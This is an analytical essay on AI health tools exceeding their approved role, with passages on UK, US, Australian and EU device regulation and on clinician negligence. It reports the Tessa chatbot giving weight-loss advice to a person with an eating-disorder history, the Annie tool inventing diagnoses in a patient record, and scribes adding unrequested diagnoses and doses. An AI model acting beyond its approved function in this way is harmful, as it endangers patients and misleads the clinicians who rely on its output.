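The chatbot Tessa shows how an update can go wrong between a vendor and an operator. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had offered it free since February 2022. It was approved to deliver an eating disorder prevention programme based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the design team, told the broadcaster Michigan Public that the version her team had tested could give only prewritten responses, because they did not think AI was ready for these users.

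Cass, the company that ran Tessa, changed the chatbot in 2022. Its founder, Michiel Rauws, said a "systems upgrade" included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. Its reply mentioned healthy eating habits. When she asked for more detail, it replied with advice that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and recommended no more than 2,000 calories a day and a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000. Maxwell posted about the advice and sent screenshots to the charity NEDA, which took Tessa down within 24 hours.

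Both organisations apologised, but they disagreed about who was to blame. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered it. Both accounts could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody at NEDA realised that one would let the chatbot compose its own answers. NEDA was still describing Tessa as a fixed program when the story broke, although Gizmodo found a 2019 paper that described the product Tessa came from as based on machine learning.

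NEDA also had some warning. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, reported that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said that this line came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied it. Rauws also said that NEDA complained in early 2023 about an answer from the generative feature, but Thompson said she did not know which event he meant. If Rauws is right about that complaint, NEDA had reason to ask how a scripted chatbot could produce an unscripted answer.

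The advice to Maxwell went beyond the role. NEDA had approved a prevention programme, and weight-loss advice would have been outside it even for a user whom the advice suited. The snack advice is harder to classify. If it was in the approved script, it was a bad answer within the role, and whoever wrote or approved the script would have to explain it.

NEDA had meanwhile made Tessa's role less clear. In March 2023 Thompson told helpline volunteers that the charity would move from its human helpline towards Tessa as a "fully automated resource". She later said that the charity had never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection. People who would once have called the helpline, many of them already ill, were likely to ask Tessa questions that a prevention programme could not answer.

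### The false diagnoses in a London patient's record

The second incident involved Annie, a tool from the British company Anima Health that processes documents arriving at a GP practice. Its approved function was to suggest a summary and clinical codes for staff to review before filing. For *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) interviewed the patient, a healthy man in his mid-twenties, and examined his records.

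The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary Annie generated around that time did not mention it. It recorded chest pain and breathlessness he had never had, attributed them to likely angina, and added type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs and doses. It gave the document's source as "Health Hospital" on Care Road in "Health City". This address suggests the model composed a sample letter instead of summarising a real one, but nobody has published a technical explanation.

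A staff member responsible for checking the summaries noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but became distracted and accidentally saved the original version. The patient later received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, which he took for an administrative mix-up. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through his notes with him.

Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, called it a "one-off case of human error". That fairly describes the last step, but it does not explain why the software had invented a medical history. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Anima did not respond to Nolan's questions, so the only fault publicly acknowledged was that of the person who pressed the wrong button.

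This error was badly wrong, but it fell within Annie's role. Annie's job was to summarise diagnoses in hospital letters, and if the man had really had angina and diabetes, the surgery would have wanted both in the summary. Annie would have exceeded its role if a real letter had described chest pain without naming a cause and Annie had added angina. The nurse's suspicion was also partly luck, since diabetes is surprising in a healthy man of 25. In the record of a 70-year-old with high blood pressure, the same entry might have gone unquestioned for years.

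### Why nobody knows how often this happens

No public register records when AI systems exceed their role in health or social care, so nobody can say how often it happens. Healthwatch England collects patients' experiences, but people volunteer them, so the total depends partly on how much attention AI is getting. It received 89% of its 2025 feedback about AI in the second half of the year, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026). That increase could reflect wider use, greater awareness or more mistakes.

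The AI Incident Database, a public collection, lists Tessa as incident 545 and gathers press coverage of it, including VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023). A collection built from press coverage contains what journalists found worth reporting. Lawsuits over chatbot advice and accounts of errors in social work records add more cases, but they do not establish the total number.

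Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many consultations each AI scribe records and what it is approved to do. The NHS in England uses 27 different scribes, according to The Next Web. Existing reports rarely distinguish between tools that exceed their role and tools that perform it badly. Healthwatch England's evidence includes two accounts of the second kind. One patient said that an AI summary could leave out important information, and in another case a scribe omitted a consultant's instruction about a repeat prescription.

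Tests cannot establish how often systems exceed their role in practice, because researchers choose the questions and often choose difficult ones. Complaints also miss cases where the system's addition seems reasonable. If an AI scribe adds a sensible blood test that nobody mentioned, and the GP orders it, the system has exceeded its role, but probably no one will report it.

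## When an added function makes the product a medical device

An AI scribe is probably a medical device in British law if its vendor designed it to suggest blood tests, but probably not if it suggests one by accident, even when the words on the screen are identical. The maker of a medical device must compile evidence that it is safe, register it with the MHRA and report serious incidents. For riskier devices, an independent body must also check the evidence before sale.

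### The British test

Under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Being used in a hospital does not by itself make software a device. The MHRA gives the example of software that only reproduces a medical text. A doctor may consult the text while making a diagnosis, but she relies on her own knowledge to make it.

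In its guidance of 29 July 2026, the MHRA applies this test to nine hypothetical products, four of which fall under device law. Each of those four resembles an administrative product with an added function or marketing claim.

| Administrative product | What makes a similar product a device |
|---|---|
| Summarises the consultation | The vendor claims that the summary guides diagnosis and treatment |
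| Summarises the consultation | Users can ask for "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments |
| Drafts a letter from the consultation and the patient's record | The product also analyses test results and suggests diagnoses |
| Arranges information into forms for a clinician to confirm | The product decides which tests the patient needs and orders them itself |

In every administrative example a clinician reviews the output, and the maker does not intend the product to add clinical information of its own.

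The "insights" example resembles the overnight update described earlier, in which a new button appears beside the draft note. The MHRA's hypothetical vendor describes its product as a note-taker, puts a warning beside the feature and mentions insights only in its sales material. The MHRA still treats the product as a medical device, because the vendor built the feature and offered it to users. The regulator tells manufacturers to reconsider whether a product is a device every time they change it.

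The example of the product that orders tests is less clear, because it also saves transcripts to the patient's record without review. The MHRA does not specify whether saving them without review would be enough on its own to make the product a medical device. The law firm Bristows thinks it probably would, since it is hard to describe a tool as helping a clinician with paperwork if no clinician sees the result (*Bristows' New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*).

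Once a scribe is a device, its class determines who checks it. The maker of a Class I device declares compliance itself, but from Class IIa upwards an independent organisation called an approved body must certify the product. A scribe belongs in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", which the MHRA interprets broadly. The phrase covers software that calculates the probability of a disease, if the maker means clinicians to rely on that figure when choosing treatment. It also covers software that is claimed to support a clinician in diagnostic tasks. If a vendor advertises its new button as help with diagnosis, the scribe has therefore probably gone from being unregulated as a device to needing outside certification.

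### Crossing the line by accident

The invented line about apixaban did not make that scribe a medical device, because unintended outputs do not in themselves change a product's purpose. The MHRA still expects makers to keep each product within its purpose and to consider what its presentation would lead a reasonable user to expect.

Bristows point out that this expectation is problematic because the MHRA has no jurisdiction over software that is not a device. They suggest it might still have consequences in two ways. The MHRA could treat a vendor's failure to limit its product as an implied claim that the product has a medical purpose, which would bring it within device law. The failure could also breach DCB0129, the NHS safety standard for suppliers, and the vendor could lose its NHS customers.

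One stray line about apixaban would hardly amount to an implied claim. The argument would be stronger if the scribe proposed treatment changes in a large share of its notes and the vendor knowingly left this alone because customers liked it. A fault kept for that reason can become hard to distinguish from an intended feature.

### The dispute over the July guidance

The MHRA's July guidance reversed the position NHS suppliers had been working under. According to Bristows, the MHRA published ambiguous guidance on digital mental health products in February 2025, and NHS England then issued its own guidance, which in effect treated every scribe as a device. Suppliers needed a Class I registration to join NHS England's list. Its national chief clinical information officer also ordered a halt to unapproved scribes, which confused vendors and went beyond the two bodies' joint position, according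 to a summary in Citeline's *Expert*. When the July guidance came out, NHS England removed the explanation of device law from its own guidance.

In a joint letter to the health service, NHS England and the MHRA defended the new position as clearer and in line with the "risk-proportionate approach" called for by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. They argue that, legally, documenting a consultation is administrative work, however useful the document is to whoever makes the next decision.

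The Royal College of Physicians disputes that description. It calls scribes "inference machines" because they select what is important enough to include in a summary, and argues that a summary that informs a diagnosis is effectively decision support. If a scribe harms a patient, the College expects responsibility to fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts. Dr Anne Kinderlerer, its lead on digital health, warned that under-regulation now could lead to a larger correction after something goes wrong.

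BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that other doctors and patient advocates object to the MHRA relying on clinicians to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess. One of their concerns is "lossy compression", in which the software discards sound it classes as inessential before transcribing the rest. A GP who checks a draft against the transcript would not find anything lost this way.

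A summary involves selection, as the College says, but a medical secretary also selects when typing up a consultation. The statutory test depends on the maker's purpose rather than the product's influence, so the College's complaint is mainly about the test, which only legislation could change.

Patients also lost less protection than the objections suggest. Makers of Class I devices certify their own products, so under the old position no independent body had to examine an ordinary scribe before sale. The more serious loss is that the vendor of an ordinary scribe no longer has a device maker's duty to report serious incidents to the MHRA, and nobody knows how often these products go wrong.

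The boundary between an ordinary scribe and a medical device will probably matter more as scribes gain new functions. NHS England tells organisations to buy scribes that connect to the electronic patient record, and it expects these products will eventually be able to order medicines and tests. A trust could buy a scribe that needs no certification, then receive an update the following year that makes certification necessary.

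### The United States

British law treats software that suggests diagnoses to a doctor as a device. American law may not. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency explains the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
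2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The third criterion has caused the most argument. In 2022 the FDA considered software a device if it gave one specific answer rather than a list of options. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that some of the agency's conditions had no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). Since January 2026 the FDA has chosen not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option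 is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The agency's examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the change "a bit confusing", because the FDA still states that a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. The software apparently remains a device that the FDA has decided not to regulate, and the agency could reverse that decision without a change in the law.

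The fourth criterion may be harder for language models to meet. The FDA recommends that a vendor describe in plain language how it developed and validated the software, and that the output show the relevant facts about the patient and identify any that are missing. Suppose an American vendor designs a scribe to advise on apixaban. A suggestion to halve the dose might qualify for the exclusion if the scribe also shows the patient's age, weight and kidney function, and the rule it applied from the drug's labelling. The same suggestion listed under "Plan" without that information would not qualify, because the doctor could not tell the reason for it.

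Software for urgent decisions remains a device, as it was under the 2022 guidance, because it fails the fourth criterion. The FDA adds that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack may therefore escape enforcement, but similar software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours does not. For the same reason, the emergency advice that Weissman and colleagues obtained from GPT-4 and Llama-3 would probably still count as device-like under the 2026 guidance.

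The exclusion covers only software for professionals, so it does not apply to a booking assistant that recommends a treatment to a patient, however well the assistant explains the recommendation.

### Australia and the European Union

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), treats an AI scribe as a medical device if it suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations. Some decision-support software is exempt from registration. A scribe qualifies only if its sole purpose is to give recommendations to a health professional. It must not replace clinical judgement or analyse information from another medical device, and it must show how it produced each recommendation. These conditions resemble the American criteria, but the TGA still regards exempt software as a device, and the maker must notify the agency and meet safety standards. Amendments to the exemption were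 due to take effect on 1 November 2026, according to *TGA Regulation and AI Scribes*, a page by Lyrebird Health, which sells an AI scribe.

The TGA's worked examples closely follow the MHRA's. Both agencies accept that a scribe can draft a letter using information from the patient's record without becoming a device, but the TGA adds that such a scribe does not determine which parts of the record are relevant. A scribe that chooses which past illnesses to mention in a referral might therefore be administrative in Britain and a device in Australia, which would partly meet the Royal College's objection. However, the same TGA guidance elsewhere links selection to device status only where the selection leads to diagnostic or treatment suggestions, so the position is uncertain.

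The TGA has also checked what scribes on the Australian market do. In July 2025 it said users had reported that scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" beyond their stated purpose, as quoted in The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny*. It then identified about 100 suppliers, received 40 replies to a voluntary survey and examined the 12 most widely used products. Eight had functions that probably made them devices, two needed further investigation and two were unlikely to be devices, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). The result covers the scribes doctors are most likely to use, but it may not hold for other suppliers' products.

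Many of these products began as transcription tools, and the TGA thinks some suppliers may never have considered device law. Suppliers will now find it harder to plead ignorance. In August 2026 Tracey Duffy, who heads the agency's product quality division, announced a move to compliance action and listed "scope creep" among her concerns, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026). A vendor whose update adds a therapeutic function must remove the function, qualify for the exemption, or stop supplying the product until it is on the register. Nobody seems to have published a similar review of the scribes used in British surgeries.

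Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, whether software is a medical device also depends on the maker's stated purpose, but the regulation classifies software more strictly than the older rules that still apply in Great Britain. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A scribe designed to advise on blood thinners could plausibly fall into Class III, since the wrong dose can cause a fatal stroke or bleed.

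The EU has not issued definitive guidance on ordinary AI scribes. Bristows mentions longstanding rumours that the EU's borderline committee is considering a case referred by the Norwegian regulator. The EU regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, so a vendor cannot assume that the MHRA's July guidance covers a GP surgery in Belfast.

### ChatGPT Health and the disclaimer

If the maker's stated purpose decides whether a product is a medical device, a vendor might hope to avoid that classification with a disclaimer. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can draw on a user's health records. OpenAI offers it to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, and states in its announcement that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

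In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile of Harvard argue that this disclaimer fails. Under the American statute, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, treatment or prevention. The FDA need not accept the maker's account of that intention, and may also consider the product's design, its distribution and what the maker knows about its actual use. OpenAI acknowledges that people routinely ask its original chatbot about their health, so some users of the health version will use it to try to avoid seeing a doctor about a cough or a blemish. If OpenAI has not built guardrails to prevent this, Martin and Peile conclude, diagnosis is part of the product's intended use.

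A maker can foresee a use without intending it. People look up symptoms on search engines and weigh food on kitchen scales to manage their diabetes. The makers know this, but few people would call either product a medical device. American regulations give this distinction some support. Under them, a company does not intend a new use of an authorised device merely because it knows that health professionals use the device that way. OpenAI could not rely on this rule directly, because ChatGPT Health is not an authorised device and its users are mostly patients, but the rule suggests that knowledge alone is weak evidence of intention.

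The premise about guardrails also needs better evidence. The Petrie-Flom Center essay notes that the advertisements mention no safeguards against misuse, but the product may still have them. To find out, a regulator would have to describe symptoms to the chatbot, ask what is causing them, and see what it answers.

Unlike kitchen scales, ChatGPT Health has "Health" in its name, and OpenAI invites people to upload their records so that the answers concern their own bodies. If the chatbot regularly tells users which illness they probably have, the disclaimer contradicts what OpenAI built and should carry little weight. The disclaimer is much more credible if the chatbot only explains what a cholesterol result measures. The FDA also chooses not to enforce device rules against some low-risk software for patients, so ChatGPT Health could legally be a device without OpenAI having to follow those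 rules in practice.

Both the TGA and the MHRA reject contradictory disclaimers, but the TGA gives foreseeable use more weight. The MHRA treats foreseeable misuse mainly as a risk to reduce, while the TGA also takes account of how a reasonable person would use the product, given its design, functions and marketing. Martin and Peile's argument would therefore be much easier to make in Australia than in Britain.

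### Becoming the maker by changing the purpose

Under Article 16 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that could affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. For example, if a company buys a certified app that measures wounds from photographs and resells it as a tool for predicting infection, it needs its own evidence that the predictions are safe, because the original manufacturer's evidence covers only measurement.

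Article 16 does not apply directly when the original product was never a medical device. If an application developer builds a diagnostic assistant on a general chatbot and sells it under its own name, the developer is the manufacturer of a new device. The British regulations have the same result, because their definition of a manufacturer includes a person who gives a ready-made product a medical purpose to market it under their own name.

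Operators' position is less certain. A GP who asks an AI scribe for a diagnosis has misused it but has not become a manufacturer. A hospital that sets up a chatbot to suggest diagnoses on its own wards comes closer to making a device. EU law allows health institutions to make devices for their own use without meeting all the usual requirements, but only if no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. They also may not pass the device to another organisation, so a hospital that shares its chatbot instructions with a neighbouring hospital could lose the exemption.

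The EU's AI Act contains a parallel rule. It places most duties for a high-risk AI system on the "provider", usually the company that developed it. If an operator or anyone else changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, they become the provider under Article 25. This also applies to general-purpose systems. AI that is itself a medical device is high-risk if an independent body has to certify it, and the Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. If a hospital configures a general chatbot to rank its emergency patients by urgency, the hospital becomes the provider and has to manage the risks, keep technical records and arrange human oversight.

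A disclaimer can help a model developer more here than under device law. When someone else becomes the provider, the developer normally has to cooperate and supply the necessary technical information. The developer does not have that duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The hospital could then have all the provider's duties without some of the information it needs to fulfil them.

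The device rule already applies, but the AI Act's high-risk duties have been postponed. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delays them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives both dates. The Act does not apply to a doctor's surgery in England, but a British vendor must comply with it when selling in the EU.

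### What device status changes in a claim

Device status would give the patient in the apixaban case better evidence. A device maker has to keep a file recording the risks it identified, including foreseeable misuse, and what it did about them. Her lawyers could ask for that file. If it listed invented dose changes as a risk and the vendor had relied on a warning when a filter was available, she would have a strong argument that the vendor was careless. The vendor of an ordinary scribe has to keep a safety file under the NHS standard, but no device regulator requires it to investigate incidents after sale.

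A breach of device law does not by itself prove negligence. Suppose the vendor had added an uncertified function that suggested doses, and it produced the line about apixaban. The patient would still have to show that the breach caused her stroke. If an approved body would have certified the same software with the same fault, the missing certificate made no difference to her. She would do better to argue that the tests required for certification would have exposed the fault.

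In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a product liability case about an artificial hip, the High Court treated compliance with regulatory standards as evidence that the product was acceptably safe, but not as a complete defence. Device status also does not settle whether software counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so an AI scribe could be a medical device but not a product under the Act.

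Medical device regulation and liability are more closely connected in the EU. Under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. The maker can try to rebut the presumption. This presumption could well apply to an AI scribe that suggests diagnoses without being certified as a medical device.

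In the United States, by contrast, device status can protect the maker from liability. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008) that federal law bars many state-law claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Most devices reach the market by a less demanding route, which generally gives no such protection.

The Royal College's prediction that responsibility will shift to clinicians and trusts is therefore about evidence as well as law. No rule of English law transfers a vendor's liability to a GP merely because a scribe falls outside device regulation, and any duty of care the vendor owes does not depend on registration. But a claimant has to prove her case with whatever records exist. The GP's signature is on the note, while there may be no record of why the vendor let the software write freely under "Plan".

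## Staff who rely on an unsanctioned suggestion

The GP is the easiest person for the patient to blame for the apixaban note, because she signed it. The patient would still have to prove that the GP fell below the standard of care, and the GP's employer and a state indemnity scheme would normally pay any damages.

### Bolam and Bolitho

The test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy after his doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, and doctors then disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that the supporting opinion must withstand logical analysis. Legal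 Futures' *The evolving standard* calls this "an important control", although judges seldom use it to reject the evidence of respectable experts.

The standard of care depends on the post, not the person who holds it. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the Court of Appeal refused to lower it for junior doctors still learning, so a trainee who has never used an AI scribe has no special excuse. Staff without clinical training must also meet a standard. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist gave a man with a head injury a misleadingly long waiting time, and he went home and deteriorated. The Supreme Court asked what a competent, well-informed receptionist would have told him. A court could ask the same about a receptionist who passes on an AI booking assistant's advice to skip a tablet.

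### What the Legal Statement adds

The Legal Statement keeps the *Bolam* test and describes reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", in a passage quoted by Clyde & Co. Experts would tell the court what a reasonable GP does with a draft note, and the court would also consider official guidance. NHS England's instruction to review outputs before acting on them would therefore count against a GP who acted on one without reviewing it.

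The barrister Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, identifies six kinds of professional failing in the Statement. A professional may choose a system without due diligence, use it without understanding it, conceal its use from the client, feed it confidential information, rely on it without adequate testing, or fail to oversee its output. The examples concern lawyers. A salaried GP rarely chooses or tests her own scribe, so her most likely failings are poor understanding and poor oversight. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*, the Statement's drafters think a professional who does not oversee a system's outputs "is likely to be found negligent". They also expect professionals to be able to explain, at least broadly, how the system works. A GP probably needs to know that a scribe can write a plan nobody discussed, because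 otherwise she has no reason to check for one.

A professional can also be negligent for not using AI. According to Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*, the Statement's medical example is a radiologist who does not use a reasonably priced system that is extremely effective at finding tumours. The standard of care rises as such tools become normal. A GP who types her own notes is not yet at risk of a negligence claim, because many competent GPs still do the same.

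### Following a suggestion that is wrong

Suppose the GP does read the line about apixaban, thinks it sensible because of the bruising, and leaves it in. The patient must show that no responsible body of GPs would have halved the dose on the information available, and she would probably succeed. For her heart condition, prescribing guidance reserves the lower dose mainly for people who meet two of three criteria: being 80 or over, weighing 60 kg or less, and having raised creatinine, a marker of poor kidney function. Severely reduced kidney function can also justify it. The patient is 76 and bruising is not a criterion, which the GP could have checked in a minute.

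The scribe's part in the decision matters more if the GP's defence is instead that they reasonably relied on a tool that turned out to be wrong. Clyde & Co accept that a claim against a clinician can fail on this ground, leaving the patient to pursue the companies behind the tool. In *Damned if they do, damned if they don't*, Browne Jacobson expect courts to examine whether the clinician chose the right tool and gave it the right data. Unlike a radiologist using an approved and tested cancer detector, a GP who took dosing advice from a note-taker could not answer those questions well.

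The GP might compare herself to the junior doctor in *Wilsher*, who put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery and asked a registrar to check it. The registrar missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal found the registrar negligent but not the junior, who had done his duty by asking. However, the hospital employed the registrar to supervise such decisions, and nobody at the surgery had approved the scribe for that purpose. Her best defence is a clinical reason for the lower dose that responsible GPs would share and that does not depend on the scribe.

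### Rejecting a suggestion that is right

At the patient's next visit, the scribe adds "Ask about black stools". The GP deletes the line because the scribe is not supposed to give clinical advice, and a week later the patient collapses from internal bleeding.

To win, the patient has to show that any responsible GP would have asked the question, given what this GP knew. It is not enough to show that the software was right, or that similar software outperforms GPs on average. The deleted line helps her because it proves that the GP was shown the possibility. The scribe's lack of authority is a poor excuse for ignoring it. If a receptionist had made the same suggestion, the GP would have had to consider whether it was a good one, even though receptionists do not diagnose.

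The GP's best defence is a reason based on the patient, preferably written down at the time. For example, she may have already asked about bleeding, or a recent blood count may have been normal. White (2025), in *Common medicolegal dilemmas healthcare professionals are facing with the use of AI*, passes on advice that doctors should feel confident rejecting an output they believe is wrong, and should not defer to AI to protect themselves from blame. The Statement's radiologist example is of little help to this patient because it assumes a tool of proven effectiveness. Even so, a scribe that produces ten unrequested suggestions an hour gives the GP ten more things to consider, because she can't safely dismiss them all unread.

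### Signing without noticing

In the original incident, the GP never considered the dose, so experts who say that some doctors would have reduced it do not help her.

A closer precedent is *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), brought by three women who developed cervical cancer after screeners had reported their smears as negative. The Court of Appeal approved three questions: what was on the slide, whether a screener using reasonable care could have failed to see it, and whether a competent screener who did see it could have treated the slide as negative. In the GP's case, the draft plainly contained the halved dose, and no competent GP who noticed an invented decision would have let it stand, so the dispute would be about whether a careful reader could have missed it.

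The GP might call evidence that most of her colleagues skim their drafts. This would support her under *Bolam*, but a judge could reject the practice under *Bolitho*. Signing medication changes unread is hard to defend when NHS England and the MHRA both warn that these products can produce false information. She would do better to argue that this error was easy to miss. That argument might work for an omission or one altered digit in a list of 14 drugs, but it would be difficult to make about a new dose of a blood thinner under "Plan" in a note about a knee, so on these facts she was probably negligent.

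### Using an unapproved chatbot

Suppose instead that the GP describes the bruising to a public chatbot that the surgery has not approved, and follows its advice. Breaking the surgery's policy does not automatically make her negligent towards the patient. The patient must still show that no responsible GP would have given the resulting treatment, and that the treatment harmed her. If the chatbot gave the same advice as any textbook, the breach of policy caused no injury.

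The breach does remove some of the GP's arguments, since she can't point to an employer's assessment of the tool or to training in its use. The drafters regard due diligence as especially important when a system is new or comes from an untested provider. The GP could reply that chatbots are now common in practice. The Uppsala figures imply that about 7% of UK GPs ask one for possible diagnoses, and *Bolam* does not require a majority. But the survey recorded only that GPs ask for possible diagnoses, not whether a responsible body of them acts on the answers without checking.

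Her best defence is that she used the chatbot to widen her list of possibilities, then checked its answer against the patient and a recognised source. Clyde & Co advise clinicians to record why they used the tool, the prompt they typed, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. A missing record can also help the claimant, because courts may view a claimant's evidence generously where the defendant's own breach has made something hard to prove. Mandagere notes that the drafters would consider this approach if a professional should have recorded a decision about an output's reliability but did not.

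The GP may also have broken patient confidentiality, even if the advice was good. White warns that deleting a patient's name may not make the information anonymous, because other details can identify her.

### The American standard

Malpractice law in the United States varies by state, but negligence has traditionally meant departing from customary practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, argues that custom gives doctors little guidance on AI, because they do not yet customarily use it and are not yet negligent if they do not. A doctor could face a claim for following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a correct one.

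American law differs from English law mainly in how it treats poor practice that is widespread among doctors. If nearly all GPs skimmed their AI notes, an English judge could still call the practice illogical and find against a GP who did so. In a US state that follows custom strictly, a doctor who did the same would have a much stronger defence. Many states have moved towards asking what a reasonable doctor would do, and in 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often influence courts, approved a new summary that relies less on custom. A jury usually decides the question in America, whereas a judge decides it alone in England.

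### Whether a human check catches the error

All these rules assume that a competent person who checks an AI system's output will usually find a serious mistake. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that official guidance repeatedly calls for a human check but seldom explains when it should happen or how an organisation would know it was effective.

The most direct test is a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with errors the researchers had planted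 in three of the six cases.

Doctors with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages seem to cover all six cases, so the effect on the three altered ones was probably larger. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may never have seen the errors.

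The trial had no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez observes, so it does not show that training is useless. The cases were also written exercises with nobody at risk, and a surgery would soon stop using a tool that was wrong half the time.

Live conversation is closer to a GP's work. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, chosen to be difficult. The researchers randomly assigned each consultation to have an AI assistant or no outside help. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The researchers did not plant errors in the assistant's suggestions. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis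 matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. This difference in agreement could be due to chance, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

The doctors in the 38.8% made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion. The central argument of *Complementary Vulnerabilities* is that a second reader adds little protection on cases that fool both readers. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a trial of AI for lung pathology. The software displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these, but in 81 of those 93 the unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong. Only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong, so these specialists, using a mostly accurate tool, were rarely misled.

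References can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in 48 decisions the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 of these decisions when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to think the sources supported the AI.

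Reliance on AI advice varies with the people and the task. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, who were mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. The same paper cites a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind. Experience gives some protection. In an older mammogram experiment reviewed by Sánchez, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

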